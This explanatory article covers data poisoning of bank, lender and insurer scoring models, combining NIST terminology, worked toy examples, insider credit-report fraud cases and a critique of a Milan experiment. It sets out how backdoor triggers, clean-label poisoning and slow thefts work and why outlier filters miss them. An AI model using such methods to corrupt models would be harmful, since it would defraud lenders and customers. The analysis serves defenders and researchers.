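# Why attackers poison training data: fraud through scoring models and sabotage by insiders

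## How scoring models are trained, and why someone would corrupt the data

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, changes or removes a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Banks, lenders and insurers are natural targets because so many of their decisions rest on scoring models, which give each payment, loan application or claim a number that determines whether it is approved. An outsider who can change that number can steal money. An insider, someone with authorised access to the data, code or model, can do the same, and can also sabotage the model out of anger at an employer.

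### One payment, from purchase to retraining

Suppose somebody uses a card at 23:40 on a Tuesday to buy a €380 phone from an online shop. The bank's software turns the purchase into features, the measured facts the model uses. Some describe the purchase alone, such as the amount, the hour and the type of shop. Others summarise the card's history, such as how far €380 exceeds the cardholder's usual spending. Fraud detectors usually depend on these aggregated features, as Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, a paper with a co-author at the payments firm Worldline. This limits a thief, who controls the purchase but not the card's history.

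The model computes a score from the features, say 0.05, which the bank reads as a five per cent chance of fraud. The bank blocks every payment that scores at or above a chosen threshold, say 0.04. A false positive is an honest payment that the bank blocks, and a false negative is a fraud that it lets through. Suppose that 20 of an evening's 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the bank blocks 60 payments, 15 of them frauds. That makes 45 false positives and five false negatives. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the fraud but also block more honest payments.

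The bank learns only later whether its decision at 23:40 was a mistake, when the cardholder disputes the payment or, if the bank stopped it, when an investigator calls the customer. The finding, "fraud" or "legitimate", becomes the label, which is the answer recorded as correct for a training example. A payment that nobody disputes normally counts as legitimate, so a theft that the victim overlooks is recorded as an honest purchase.

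The last step is retraining. Lunghi and colleagues note that a fraud detector has to keep adapting as customers' habits change, so the bank refits the model from time to time on recent payments and their labels. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a loop of training and updating, deployment, and operation with feedback, in which the outputs of one round become inputs to a later one. A false record can therefore affect more than the next model. That model's decisions affect which payments go through and which ones someone checks, and the results supply the labels for the model after that.

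### Who can change what the model learns

A very crude scoring model can show what a false record does. Suppose the model only looks up past payments of the same kind (late evening, online, electronics) and computes the share that were fraudulent. The bank has records of 200 such payments, ten of them fraudulent, so the score is 10/200 = 0.05 and the bank blocks the phone purchase.

A thief who can only make payments could add honest ones of the same kind, perhaps at a shop run by a friend. He needs 51 of them to bring the score just under 0.04, since 10/251 ≈ 0.0398. A clerk with permission to edit labels can relabel three frauds as legitimate, which lowers the score to 7/200 = 0.035, and the next payment with a stolen card passes. Real models weigh many features at once, so the arithmetic is messier, but the difference between 51 purchases and three edits gives a fair idea of how much access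 matters.

Customers are the largest group and have the least access. Any card purchase can become a training example, and a customer who disputes a payment, honestly or not, also supplies a label. Data suppliers are further upstream. FINOS, a foundation where financial firms jointly develop open-source software, lists market data, credit references and anti-money-laundering watchlists among the outside feeds that could carry poisoned records into a financial institution.

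Annotators, who decide the labels, may be the bank's own fraud investigators or contract staff at another firm. Employees in technical roles can alter the most. A database administrator can edit stored payments and labels, and an engineer can change the code that computes the features. Whoever maintains the finished model can overwrite its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, without changing any training examples.

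### The NIST taxonomy

The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published this edition in March 2025 and has since corrected it but not replaced it.

Attacks on a model can first be classified by when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples, and the damage persists in the trained model. In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input. For example, a thief who notices that the bank blocks late-evening purchases might buy a phone at noon instead.

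The second division is by what the attacker wants the model to do. An availability attack makes the model worse for everyone, in the extreme case until nobody can use it. If the clerk shuffled the labels of the entire payment table at random, every group of payments would drift towards the same share of fraud and the score would carry no information. An integrity attack makes the model wrong on inputs the attacker has chosen while it works normally elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several forms of integrity poisoning by how the attacker picks out those inputs:

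- Targeted poisoning aims at a few particular cases, such as one person's loan application.
- A segment attack (the NIST term is subpopulation poisoning) covers every input that shares certain features, like the late-evening electronics purchases above.
- A hidden trigger, or backdoor, works through a pattern that the attacker plants in the training data and later repeats. The clerk might relabel as legitimate every past fraud whose amount ended in 37 cents, and add more examples of the same sort. After retraining, a purchase of €380.37 could pass whatever else looked wrong with it. The attacker has to be active twice, once in the training data and again when submitting the payment.

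Lunghi and colleagues map the division between availability and integrity attacks onto the bank's two kinds of mistake. In their account, an attacker uses false positives to deny people the service and false negatives to get a forbidden transaction through. This mapping fits most payment fraud, but not all of it. An attacker who gets the bank to block one particular shop's customers is producing false positives, but this is an integrity attack under the NIST definition because the model still works for everyone else.

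NIST has a separate class, model poisoning, for attackers who change a model's parameters directly, and it treats control of the source code as a distinct capability. Some real insider incidents fall into these categories, and others involve altered business records that no model trained on. These incidents aren't strictly data poisoning, but they are evidence of who has access and what motivates them.

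Lunghi and colleagues doubt that an outsider could realistically do any of this. They argue that a fraud detector's training set is generally not online, and that a payment system processes so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to inject enough to affect training. The argument is convincing for availability attacks but weaker for segment attacks, where, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is proportional to the size of the segment. The invented thief had to shift a group of 200 payments, so the bank's millions of other payments did not protect the bank. The argument also doesn't apply to the clerk, who doesn't inject any transactions.

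The defender faces another difficulty in the thief's version, because the 51 purchases and their labels are genuine, so a check for wrong labels would find nothing to correct. Vassilev and colleagues use the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker has no control over the labels.

### Motive, goal and access

NIST classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same categories. Neither scheme has a category for motive, which is easy to confuse with goal. Motive is why attackers act, the goal is what they make the model do, and access is what they can reach in order to do it.

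The same motive can lead to different goals, and wanting money doesn't always lead to a subtle attack. Suppose two people want money from the same insurer. The first submits inflated claims for windscreen repairs and needs an integrity attack, which would make the claims model pass those claims. The second plans to ruin the model with an availability attack and then sell the insurer a clean copy of the data.

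Attackers with different motives can also share the same goal. Suppose a lender's model begins to reject sound applicants from one town. A competing lender might have corrupted the training data to pick up those customers. An employee might have done it out of resentment toward the manager of the town's branch, or a campaigner might have done it to show that automated lending is unfair. An investigator who has established the goal still does not know whom to look for.

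Grosse and colleagues add that people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost. For a thief, one can calculate both in euros. For an employee with a grudge, the damage is itself the benefit, so an attack that brings in no money may still seem worthwhile to him. Firms that ask only who could profit from a corrupted model will tend to overlook such an employee.

The table lists the main motives with invented examples. Its last column also helps indicate where an attack is likely to leave traces.

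| Motive | Invented example | Does the attacker need the model to go on working? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A gang gets a fraud detector to pass purchases at shops it controls | Yes. If the bank withdraws the model, the route closes |
| Higher pay | A loan officer on commission records bad debts as repaid, so that the model approves more applicants | Yes. The commission depends on the approvals |
| Revenge or grievance | An engineer who missed a promotion scrambles the labels before leaving | No. The failure is the aim |
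| Harm to a rival | A trader disputes genuine purchases from a competitor until a card network's model distrusts that shop | Yes, when both firms depend on the same model. No, when the rival owns it |
| Protest | Customers who object to a scoring system feed it false information | Usually no, though some want it to run long enough to fail in public |
| Political influence | A group files false reports so that a platform's moderation model hides its opponents' posts | Yes. The influence lasts only while the platform relies on the model |

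These tendencies have exceptions. An angry employee may prefer to degrade the model slowly, embarrassing a colleague for a year, rather than cause a crash that the firm repairs within days. He then needs the model to stay in use.

### How often poisoning happens in practice

The public record is thin, and most of it does not concern finance. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is probably the most direct attempt to ask practitioners about attacks. It anonymously surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 17.3 per cent had encountered some circumvention of their AI systems. Most of the incidents they described were data breaches or ordinary computer crime, or were described too vaguely to classify. Five people described an attack on a model itself. Three of these attacks were evasion, and the respondents doubted that two of the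 three were intentional. The other two were poisoning, reported by 1.4 per cent of the sample.

One of the two replies mentions only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other describes employees of a partner firm who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation, and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which made the models worse. This is the only poisoning case in the survey with a clear motive, and it involved a grievance among annotators rather than theft.

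Two replies are too few to estimate how common attacks are, and any survey would miss attacks that nobody noticed. Respondents also had trouble telling attacks from accidents. One described what looked like poisoning, where an over-represented malware family had spoiled a new model, but traced it to a badly configured filter. When asked why poisoning might not matter to them, 14 people said that no outsider could get at the training data, which was the most common answer. Eight others doubted that anyone would be motivated enough to try.

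The later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues gives some support to the first answer. In it, 71.6 per cent said third parties could not access their training data, and only 6.6 per cent said the data was public. But "third parties" here excludes employees and clients, who write the training set in the payment example. Also, ten per cent of the respondents with inaccessible training data took more than three quarters of it from public sources. Only about five per cent of each sample came from finance and insurance, or roughly seven respondents in the first survey and 13 in the second.

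Grosse and colleagues compared the practitioners' answers in their 2023 survey with an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers. Thirteen of those papers assumed an attacker who alters between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, but few practitioners reported a share of public data in that range. Published attacks therefore often require more control than an outsider would have, though an insider may well have it.

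Incident databases do not show how often training data is poisoned. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists 26 documented attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024 in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It also reports 254 results from searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for keywords such as "attack". Neither number is a count of poisoning cases. The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). It depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so a bank that finds false labels in its fraud data, corrects them and dismisses somebody will probably never appear there.

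Larger collections exist, but they cover other subjects. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a corpus of 7,714 incidents, all involving large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Of the 6,639 that the researchers could classify, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities. Such a corpus is a good record of bugs that programmers found and fixed, but it contains little information about who tampered with a credit model and why.

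Vassilev and colleagues conclude that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases they list are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None is a financial scoring model, but all three kept updating on material that outsiders sent in, and a fraud detector that retrains on its customers' payments does the same.

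Compared with this record, the figures in commercial security material look very large. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites a claim by HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, that 77 per cent of companies had identified AI-related breaches. Such a breach could be a leaked password or a stolen file. The same article reports that two in five organisations had an AI privacy breach or security incident and that one in four of these was a malicious attack. That would bring the share down to about one in ten, counting malicious attacks in general rather than only those involving training data. Vendors' pages also give estimates of the money lost to poisoning, typically without a traceable source. These estimates deserve no weight, because people outside the affected firms have only two survey replies and a few dozen catalogued attacks of all kinds to work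 from, which is too little data to calculate the losses.

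## Staff who changed credit records for money

Publicly recorded cases of poisoned models are rare, but American courts have dealt with many employees who falsified financial data for money. One such case opens *Insider Threat Study* by Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004), a review of insider crime in banking by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In the autumn of 1996, two employees of a credit union (a bank that its customers own) began altering credit reports for payment, and they continued for several months. Lenders check these records of a person's loans, card debts and missed payments before they lend.

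Both employees had permission to update the reports when new information arrived. They used it to delete negative entries from particular people's histories and to add invented positive ones. The fraud losses exceeded $215,000.

Randazzo and colleagues do not identify who paid the two employees or explain how the scheme was discovered. In several of the incidents they reviewed, outsiders paid authorised staff to change data, and the altered data sometimes led to loans for unqualified people. Lenders who relied on credit histories were among the customers who detected incidents. The 1996 case may fit these patterns, but the researchers don't connect it to them.

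Later prosecutions reveal more about who paid. The Los Angeles Times article *Fraud at Credit Bureaus Alleged* reports that in August 2004 federal prosecutors accused a California credit-repair firm of bribing staff at credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports and sell them to lenders. Credit-repair firms work for people whose unpaid bills keep them from getting a loan. One employee of the bureau Experian, who pleaded guilty, had received $300 to $500 a week for falsifying files. The indictment alleged that more than 50 businesses lost over $6 million in total when customers with inflated ratings defaulted. Prosecutors also accused two outsiders in New Jersey of reporting invented loans and repayments to the bureaus through legitimate finance firms.

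Car dealers have a similar interest, because a customer who can't get a loan usually can't buy the car. American Banker's *Five indicted in indirect loan scheme* (2005) describes charges against executives of two Denver dealerships. They allegedly bribed an employee of a car-loan company to pass on applications with forged credit reports, which cost two credit unions more than $400,000.

### How an altered file gets a loan

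The government has alleged a 2016 scheme at TransUnion, another large credit bureau, that is a close modern parallel to the credit union case. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised by Norder (2021) in *Georgian implicated in scheme to change credit scores*, an employee removed derogatory information and raised the available credit for some 80 consumers in return for more than $22,000. *Two Men From North Carolina and Georgia Charged With Scheme*, in which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania announced charges against the men who had allegedly paid her, gives the figure as $40,000. These totals work out to roughly $275 to $500 per file.

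When one of these consumers applied for a car loan, the lender requested a credit report and score from TransUnion. The bureau's scoring model used the altered history as its input. That history showed no missed payments, and the higher credit limit made existing debts look like a smaller share of what the person could borrow, which generally raises a credit score. The model therefore returned a higher score, and the lender was more likely to approve the loan. The applicant could fill in the form truthfully, because the false information came from the source that lenders use to check what applicants tell them.

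Editing a stored credit record is one of the simplest ways to commit fraud through a scoring model. The model is unchanged and correctly scores a false history. The insider needs to know only that missed payments count against a borrower, and doesn't have to wait for the model to be retrained. The customer can also check immediately whether the score has gone up. The nearest term in the NIST taxonomy is evasion, though here the attacker edits a stored record instead of disguising an application. The fraud doesn't require a model, since a false report would also mislead a loan officer. Randazzo and colleagues do not specify whether the lenders of 1996 used automated scores or had loan officers read the reports.

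According to Norder, the TransUnion scheme came to light after investigators at TD Bank noticed in late 2016 that an unusual number of fraudulent loans came from one luxury car dealership near Atlanta. They compared the borrowers' credit reports with earlier ones and found that the scores had often risen drastically. TransUnion then established that a single employee had made all the changes without documenting any reasons.

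Experian, by contrast, told the Los Angeles Times that its own monitoring had caught its employee, and a spokesman took this as proof that the industry's security was sound. That conclusion seems generous, because the alleged scheme had already run for about a year. The employee had also passed a rigorous screening and was one of relatively few people allowed to change files.

### What happens when a lender trains on altered files

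Reports of these cases cover the bad loans but not any later retraining, so this invented example illustrates the likely effect. Suppose a lender has made 1,000 loans to people with clean histories, of which 20 defaulted, and 1,000 to people with recent missed payments, of which 150 defaulted. Its model uses these default rates as scores, 2 per cent for a clean history and 15 per cent for one with missed payments. Someone at the bureau then changes the files of 80 people to show clean histories. The lender approves all 80, and half of them eventually default.

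In the lender's training data, the false history is a feature and the outcome of the loan is the label. As long as nobody has defaulted, the 80 borrowers look like good customers and the score for a clean history improves slightly. After 40 defaults it gets much worse:

| When the lender retrains | Loans with a clean history | Recorded defaults | Score for a clean history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraud | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
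| Soon after the 80 loans | 1,080 | 20 | 1.9% |
| After 40 of the 80 default | 1,080 | 60 | 5.6% |
| After the same 40 default, but someone records them as repaid | 1,080 | 20 | 1.9% |

The link between a good history and repayment has weakened. Applicants with missed payments used to carry 7.5 times the risk of those with clean histories, but in the retrained model the ratio is 2.7. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 5 per cent, it now turns away all applicants with clean histories, nearly all of whom are honest. The fraudsters lose too, because a cleaned file no longer gets anyone a loan.

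Retraining counters the fraud here because the labels are true. An insider who wanted the model to keep giving cleaned files good scores would also have to falsify the outcomes, as in the last row. The invented loans and repayments in the California indictment come closer to that, because if a bureau trained a model on them, each would supply both a false history and a false record of repayment. But the defendants allegedly wanted to raise particular people's scores, so any change to a later model would have been a side effect, not data poisoning.

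As with the card payments, the effect depends on the size of the group. With 100,000 clean-history loans and 2,000 defaults, the same 80 people would raise the score only from 2.00 to 2.04 per cent. A bureau's national model would probably not change noticeably, but a lender's model for luxury-car loans around Atlanta might.

Even if TransUnion restored the true histories in its own database, a lender that trains on the reports it saved at the time of each application would still have the false ones. The lender would need a list of the affected borrowers to find them.

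### Who commits insider fraud

The most detailed profile comes from *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a successor to the 2004 review. It examined 80 frauds from 2005 onwards, mostly against American banks, credit unions, insurers and similar firms. Insiders committed 67 of these, and the other 13 were external cases for comparison. The researchers worked from Secret Service files and chose insider cases that had enough detail and involved the offender's use of information technology. These criteria excluded many tellers who took cash from a drawer. All but one of the 67 insider cases ended in a finding of guilt.

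These insiders were mostly established employees. In the 47 cases with sufficient dates, they had worked for the organisation for an average of more than five years before the fraud began. The fraud then went undetected for an average of almost 32 months, and the victims took nearly five more months to contact law enforcement. The 32-month average may be a little high for the whole collection, since the average durations Cummings and colleagues give elsewhere for 61 cases, some of them external, work out at about 25 months.

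They also conclude that slow frauds do more damage. Frauds lasting at least 32 months cost about $479,000 on average, against $382,750 for shorter ones. The evidence is weak because the losses vary widely and the researchers found no definitive correlation. The clearer difference is that the slow frauds took much less per month, which may have helped them go unnoticed.

Very few offenders needed technical skill. Only six of the 80 cases involved someone in a technical job, and three of those were helpdesk cases. In 57 cases, the offender used access that the organisation had granted or found a non-technical way around a procedure. Randazzo and colleagues had similarly found that 87 per cent of their 23 incidents involved simple, legitimate commands. Financial gain was both the motive and the goal, which they recorded separately, for 81 per cent of the insiders. By contrast, technical staff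 carried out all four sabotage incidents.

One loan processor in the 2012 study needed little skill to steal from her employer, because her job gave her full rights to read and modify loan records. She took out two legitimate loans from her employer, then repeatedly increased the amounts in the system and withdrew the difference, about $112,000. A routine audit caught her because she had removed paperwork from her own loan file. She acted without an accomplice, and only 13 of the insider cases were known to involve collusion. Credit-report schemes are unusual in involving collusion, because the borrower gets the loan and the insider earns money only if somebody pays for the alteration.

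About half of the 61 insiders whose rank the researchers could establish were managers. The median loss was $200,106 for managers and $112,188 for non-managers (the study's summary mistakenly calls these averages). Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, and non-managers' frauds lasted 18. Cummings and colleagues suggest that managers had better access to information and less supervision.

The bureau employees who took bribes look more like the study's 14 customer-service staff. Frauds by those staff lasted only ten months on average but cost $18,350 a month, more than frauds by any other group of non-managers in the study. The TransUnion scheme allegedly ran from September to December 2016.

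How the frauds were discovered is less certain, because 45 per cent of the case files did not record it. Where the method was known, audits uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds, other non-technical means, such as customers' complaints and colleagues' suspicions, uncovered 39 per cent, and fraud-monitoring software uncovered 6 per cent. The software's share may understate its usefulness, since it may have stopped other frauds before they became criminal cases. Staff can evade audits they can predict. One offender told Randazzo and colleagues that "the end of the month was hot" and the end of the year "really hot", so he stole at other times.

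Both studies count only frauds that somebody discovered and, with few exceptions, prosecuted. Victims often avoid the courts when the sums are small, the fraud is hard to prove or the publicity would hurt them, so large and provable frauds are probably over-represented. An employee who altered credit files for ten years without anyone noticing would be missing from both studies, so the true average time to detection could be well above 32 months.

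There is also no comparison group of honest employees. A large part of any bank's staff has long service and a non-technical job, and Cummings and colleagues warn against using their profile to pick out suspects. The profile is more useful for deciding whose access to monitor. A firm that watches only its database administrators and engineers will miss most of the people in these files.

### Prosecutions since 2024

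Judges sentenced two credit union employees in 2025 for related crimes, although neither case involved altered credit reports. One, from Philadelphia, received 27 months in prison in March. He had taken out 32 loans in members' names and stolen from their accounts to support a gambling disorder, according to the trade publication CU Times (2025). His job included processing loan applications (MyChesCo, *Trusted Banker Betrays Clients, Faces Prison for $772K Fraud Scheme*).

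False loans of this kind could affect training much as a cleaned file does. Each one pairs a real member's credit history with a thief's repayments. If the thief stops paying, the training data gains another example of a good history followed by a default, even though nobody has altered the credit report.

The other employee worked in a contact centre in Washington State and was sentenced to 30 months in prison in December. SSA OIG's *‘Insider’ who facilitated $345,000 bank fraud scheme sentenced to prison* (2025), a notice from the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration, says that she began stealing customers' account information within weeks of being hired. She stole data rather than falsifying it, but her case shows that insiders can act much sooner than the five-year average in the 2012 study, and a firm that watched only its long-serving staff would have overlooked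 her.

This type of crime is also slow to appear in court records. The TransUnion employee resigned in late 2016 and spoke to the FBI in June 2017, but prosecutors did not file charges until November 2021. With a similar delay, someone who altered credit files in 2024 would not appear in court until 2029.

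## Bank fraud that also retrains the fraud detector

Retraining would tend to work against borrowers with cleaned credit files, because their defaults supply true labels. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraud in which retraining is supposed to help the thief, an outsider who steals through other people's online bank accounts. When the bank's fraud detector misses a theft, the bank records it as an honest transfer and later trains the detector on that record. This was an experiment in which the customers' transfers came from an Italian bank and the thief was a program written at the Politecnico di Milano.

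### How a theft becomes a training example

Suppose a customer usually sends about €200 at a time through her bank's website. A thief has put malware on her computer, so he can see her past transfers and make new ones in her name. He sends €700 to an account he controls. The amount is high for her but not extreme, so the fraud detector doesn't flag it, and the bank records the transfer as legitimate.

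Two weeks later the bank retrains the detector on its stored transfers, which now include the €700 theft as an example of an honest transfer. If the thief is lucky, the new version is slightly less likely to flag similar transfers, and he sends €900. Each theft that evades the detector also becomes data poisoning when the bank next retrains.

In the threat model of Paladini and colleagues, the thief chooses only how many transfers to make and the amount and time of each. The bank assigns the labels, and it labels a theft as legitimate whenever its detector misses it. NIST would still call this clean-label poisoning, even though the label is wrong. If somebody discovers the theft in time, the bank can correct the label before it retrains the detector, whereas the 51 genuine purchases had no false labels to correct.

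In the simulation, the bank puts an account on hold once the detector flags a single transfer, which ends the thefts from that account. But Paladini and colleagues assume that bank staff review only flagged transfers and that customers never report missing money, so no theft is discovered unless the detector flags a transfer. This makes the attack look more profitable than it would be. In the most damaging test, the thief took an average of €34,000 from each victim within two months, which most people would notice.

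### The simulated bank and the simulated thief

The bank's detectors were trained on 475,767 transfers that 58,508 customers made between October 2014 and February 2015. The thief had a separate, slightly larger dataset from the same bank, covering December 2012 to September 2013. Experts had checked by hand that the original transfers were legitimate, so the researchers had to add frauds, up to about 1 per cent of each set. Most of these were synthetic; at most 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds in the later set were real.

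Paladini and colleagues tested six detectors. Two, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), add up weighted features and separate fraud from legitimate transfers with a straight boundary. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees. The fourth, XGBoost, builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The fifth was a small neural network. The sixth combined the random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns what ordinary data looks like and can pick out data that deviates from it.

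All six relied heavily on aggregated features, such as how much a customer had sent to the same account in the past 30 days. They caught over 90 per cent of the frauds in the test data, but at best about one alarm in five was a real fraud.

Each simulated attack lasted two months and targeted 30 customers, whom the program picked at random from groups with different spending power. The bank retrained its detector every week in some tests and every two weeks in others. Paladini and colleagues ran each combination of settings three times and averaged the results.

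In the study, the thief has one of three levels of knowledge about the detector. With full knowledge, he has an exact copy of it and can test every transfer before sending it. With partial knowledge, he knows which features the detector uses and how often the bank retrains it, but not the algorithm or the training data. With no knowledge, he knows none of these things. In the last two cases, he trains his own model to imitate the bank's and sends only the transfers that his model passes.

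The label "no knowledge" understates what the thief knows, since he has a dataset of more than half a million transfers from the bank he is attacking and has seen some of each victim's past transfers. Paladini and colleagues concede that such a dataset is hard to get because banks don't share such data, and that they did not test what happens when the thief's data comes from elsewhere.

### What the thief stole

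With no knowledge or partial knowledge, the thief stole between €41,995 and €388,342 per attack, depending on the detector and on how boldly he acted. With full knowledge, he stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231. These figures, and those below unless stated otherwise, assume the detector is retrained every two weeks.

The detector never caught the fully informed thief. The less informed thief got 49 to 83 per cent of his attempted transfers through, and the detector eventually flagged a theft against 53 to 91 per cent of his victims.

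Partial knowledge made little difference. It consistently helped only against the random forest, and against XGBoost the best result was lower than with no knowledge. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier Politecnico study of evasion without poisoning, also found that extra knowledge did not help the attacker much until he knew everything. Its example of such an attacker is an intern at the bank. Against the random forest, full knowledge raised the best result from €65,107 to €347,093, so a gang would have reason to pay an intern. He would only have to copy the model, not change it.

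The choice of detector mattered more than the thief's partial knowledge. For the thief with no knowledge, the table shows the average result over the three levels of boldness that Paladini and colleagues tested.

| Detector | Honest transfers it flags in normal use | Average sum stolen | Victims protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with autoencoder | 9.4% | €53,000 | 85% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | 89% |
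| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | 71% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | 63% |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | 59% |
| SVM | 4.4% | €291,000 | 61% |

The boldest thief took €349,876 from the bank with the SVM, more than five times the €65,107 he took from the bank with the random forest. Paladini and colleagues observe that the thief did best against what they call shallower models, in which they include the neural network. They add that the choice of features and settings may also have affected the results.

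The second column suggests a simpler explanation, that some detectors stop more thefts because they flag more transfers of all kinds. The detectors that lost the least money are the ones that flag the most honest transfers, and the order is the same all the way down the table. A fair comparison would set all six algorithms to the same false-alarm rate, which the researchers did not do.

Some evidence suggests that random forests resist attacks better even when the models being compared detect fraud about equally well. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a study of evasion in card fraud, compared a random forest with a neural network on synthetic purchases. Both had a precision of 0.95 (the share of alarms that are real frauds), and the random forest caught 82 per cent of frauds while the neural network caught 81 per cent. Attacks that imitated honest purchases still got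 past the neural network more often in nearly every setting. The study did not include an SVM, so it does not explain why the SVM did worst in Milan.

A "greedy" thief made fewer, larger transfers and raised the amounts quickly, while a "conservative" one raised them slowly. Across six detectors and three levels of knowledge, the greedy thief stole more in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was a fully informed thief facing the neural network. With no knowledge, the greedy thief took €65,107 from the bank with the random forest, compared with €41,995 for the conservative one, and €349,876 from the bank with the SVM, compared with €187,034.

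This seems to contradict the cases Cummings and colleagues studied, in which slow insider frauds did more damage. But those frauds ran for years, while the simulation stopped after two months, which gave a patient thief little time to benefit. A thief who expects to lose access to an account within weeks, when the customer reads a statement or replaces a computer, has good reason to take as much as possible quickly.

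### How few transfers were involved

The thefts that entered the training data made up between 0.011 and 0.043 per cent of all transfers, or 55 to 203 transfers per attack, which is roughly two to seven per victim. Paladini and colleagues print these shares as percentages that the reader must multiply by 10⁻⁴, so an entry of 135.20% means 0.0135 per cent.

Two checks support this reading. First, the entries rise in steps of about 0.7, which is what one additional transfer in one of three runs would add in a dataset of this size. Second, the attack with the entry of 135.20% stole €62,549. That amounts to 64 transfers of nearly €1,000 each at 0.0135%, but more than 6,000 transfers of less than €10 each at 1.35%, which is implausible for a theft from 30 people.

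If so few examples changed the detector's behaviour, a small gang could carry out a poisoning attack. The thief in the experiment stole the money, but it is much less clear that the poisoning helped him.

### Did retraining make the thefts larger?

The main evidence for poisoning is that the thief's takings grew. When the thief had limited knowledge, the total stolen from all victims rose by an average of 21 to 128 per cent per week. Paladini and colleagues attribute this to the detector learning to treat the thief's behaviour as normal.

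The simulated thief plans more and larger transfers in each round, so his takings would have grown anyway unless the detector stopped them. They would also rise with a detector that was too lenient from the start, even if it learned nothing from his transfers.

A theft can also make the next one easier without any retraining. Suppose the customer made ten transfers of €200 last month, and the detector blocks any transfer above four times her average for the month. Her limit is €800, so the thief's €700 transfer passes. It then becomes part of her history, raising her average to €245 and her limit to €982. Suppose the bank then retrains the detector, and the theft shifts the rule from four times the average to four and a half. The limit rises to €1,105. Of the total increase of about €305, €123 comes from the retraining and the rest from the customer's altered history.

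The real detectors use many features but have the same weakness. They compute sums, counts and averages from each customer's past legitimate transfers, and the bank treats any theft it missed as legitimate. The simulation does not separate the two effects.

Separating them would take one more set of tests. The researchers could retrain the detector on the same dates but leave the thefts out of its training data, while still counting them in the customers' histories. Any extra gain for the thief in the original tests would be the effect of poisoning. Paladini and colleagues don't report this comparison, or one with a detector that the bank never retrains. They also don't report whether the poisoned detector became worse at catching other criminals.

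Some of the results give indirect evidence on whether retraining helps the thief. If retraining on thefts were his main advantage, weekly retraining should help him more than two-weekly retraining, since his thefts would enter the training data sooner. For most detectors there was no substantial difference. The exception was the neural network when the thief knew everything. He stole between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 with two-weekly retraining. This is the paper's best evidence that retraining itself can help a thief. But a thief who starts a new round after each retraining also gets more rounds in which to raise the amounts, which could also explain the difference.

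The timing of the detections also suggests that retraining played a limited part. In 34 of the 36 tests where the thief had limited knowledge and the detector was retrained every two weeks, at least half of the detections came within the first 14 days, when the detector had little or no chance to learn from the thefts. The thief's success with many of his victims therefore depended on how well his first transfers imitated their own.

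Imitation works without poisoning. In the earlier study by Carminati and colleagues, which used data of about the same size and from the same years, between 60 and 100 per cent of the fraudulent transfers evaded the detectors. In the later experiment, the rates were 49 to 83 per cent when the attacker had limited knowledge and nearly always 100 per cent with full knowledge. The two studies used different versions of the detectors, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that poisoning raised the share of thefts that evaded detection. Any benefit from poisoning would have to be in the size of the thefts, so the missing comparison is most needed for the amounts stolen.

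Retraining on undetected thefts is still a weakness in principle. The detector learns from its own mistakes as if they were correct answers, so it can't identify them, and this probably helps thieves at least sometimes. The Milan experiment doesn't measure how much it helps them.

### Why the thefts do not stand out

A common defence against poisoning is to remove training examples that lie far from all the others. Paladini and colleagues tried two versions, one that used an autoencoder and one that measured each transfer's distance from a random sample of others. Neither helped consistently. Averaged over the thief's strategies, the change in the sums stolen ranged from a 32 per cent fall to a 46 per cent rise.

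The filters failed because the thief copies the amounts and hours that are normal for each victim, so his transfers are not outliers. Checking whether the detector's overall accuracy has dropped would not help much either, because the thefts affect only a few customers, and by the time they add up to a measurable decline, the money is gone.

Paladini and colleagues attribute the swings in the sums stolen mainly to chance, since each attack picked different victims. If a defence that does nothing can appear to cut losses by a third or raise them by nearly half, smaller differences between two detectors or two strategies in their other results mean little unless they recur across many tests.

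The thief can't copy everything about the honest transfers he imitates. The money has to go to an account he controls, and if he has stolen the customer's login details, the order comes from his own device and internet connection. But these differences are too small for a filter to catch the theft.

### Training the detector on simulated thefts

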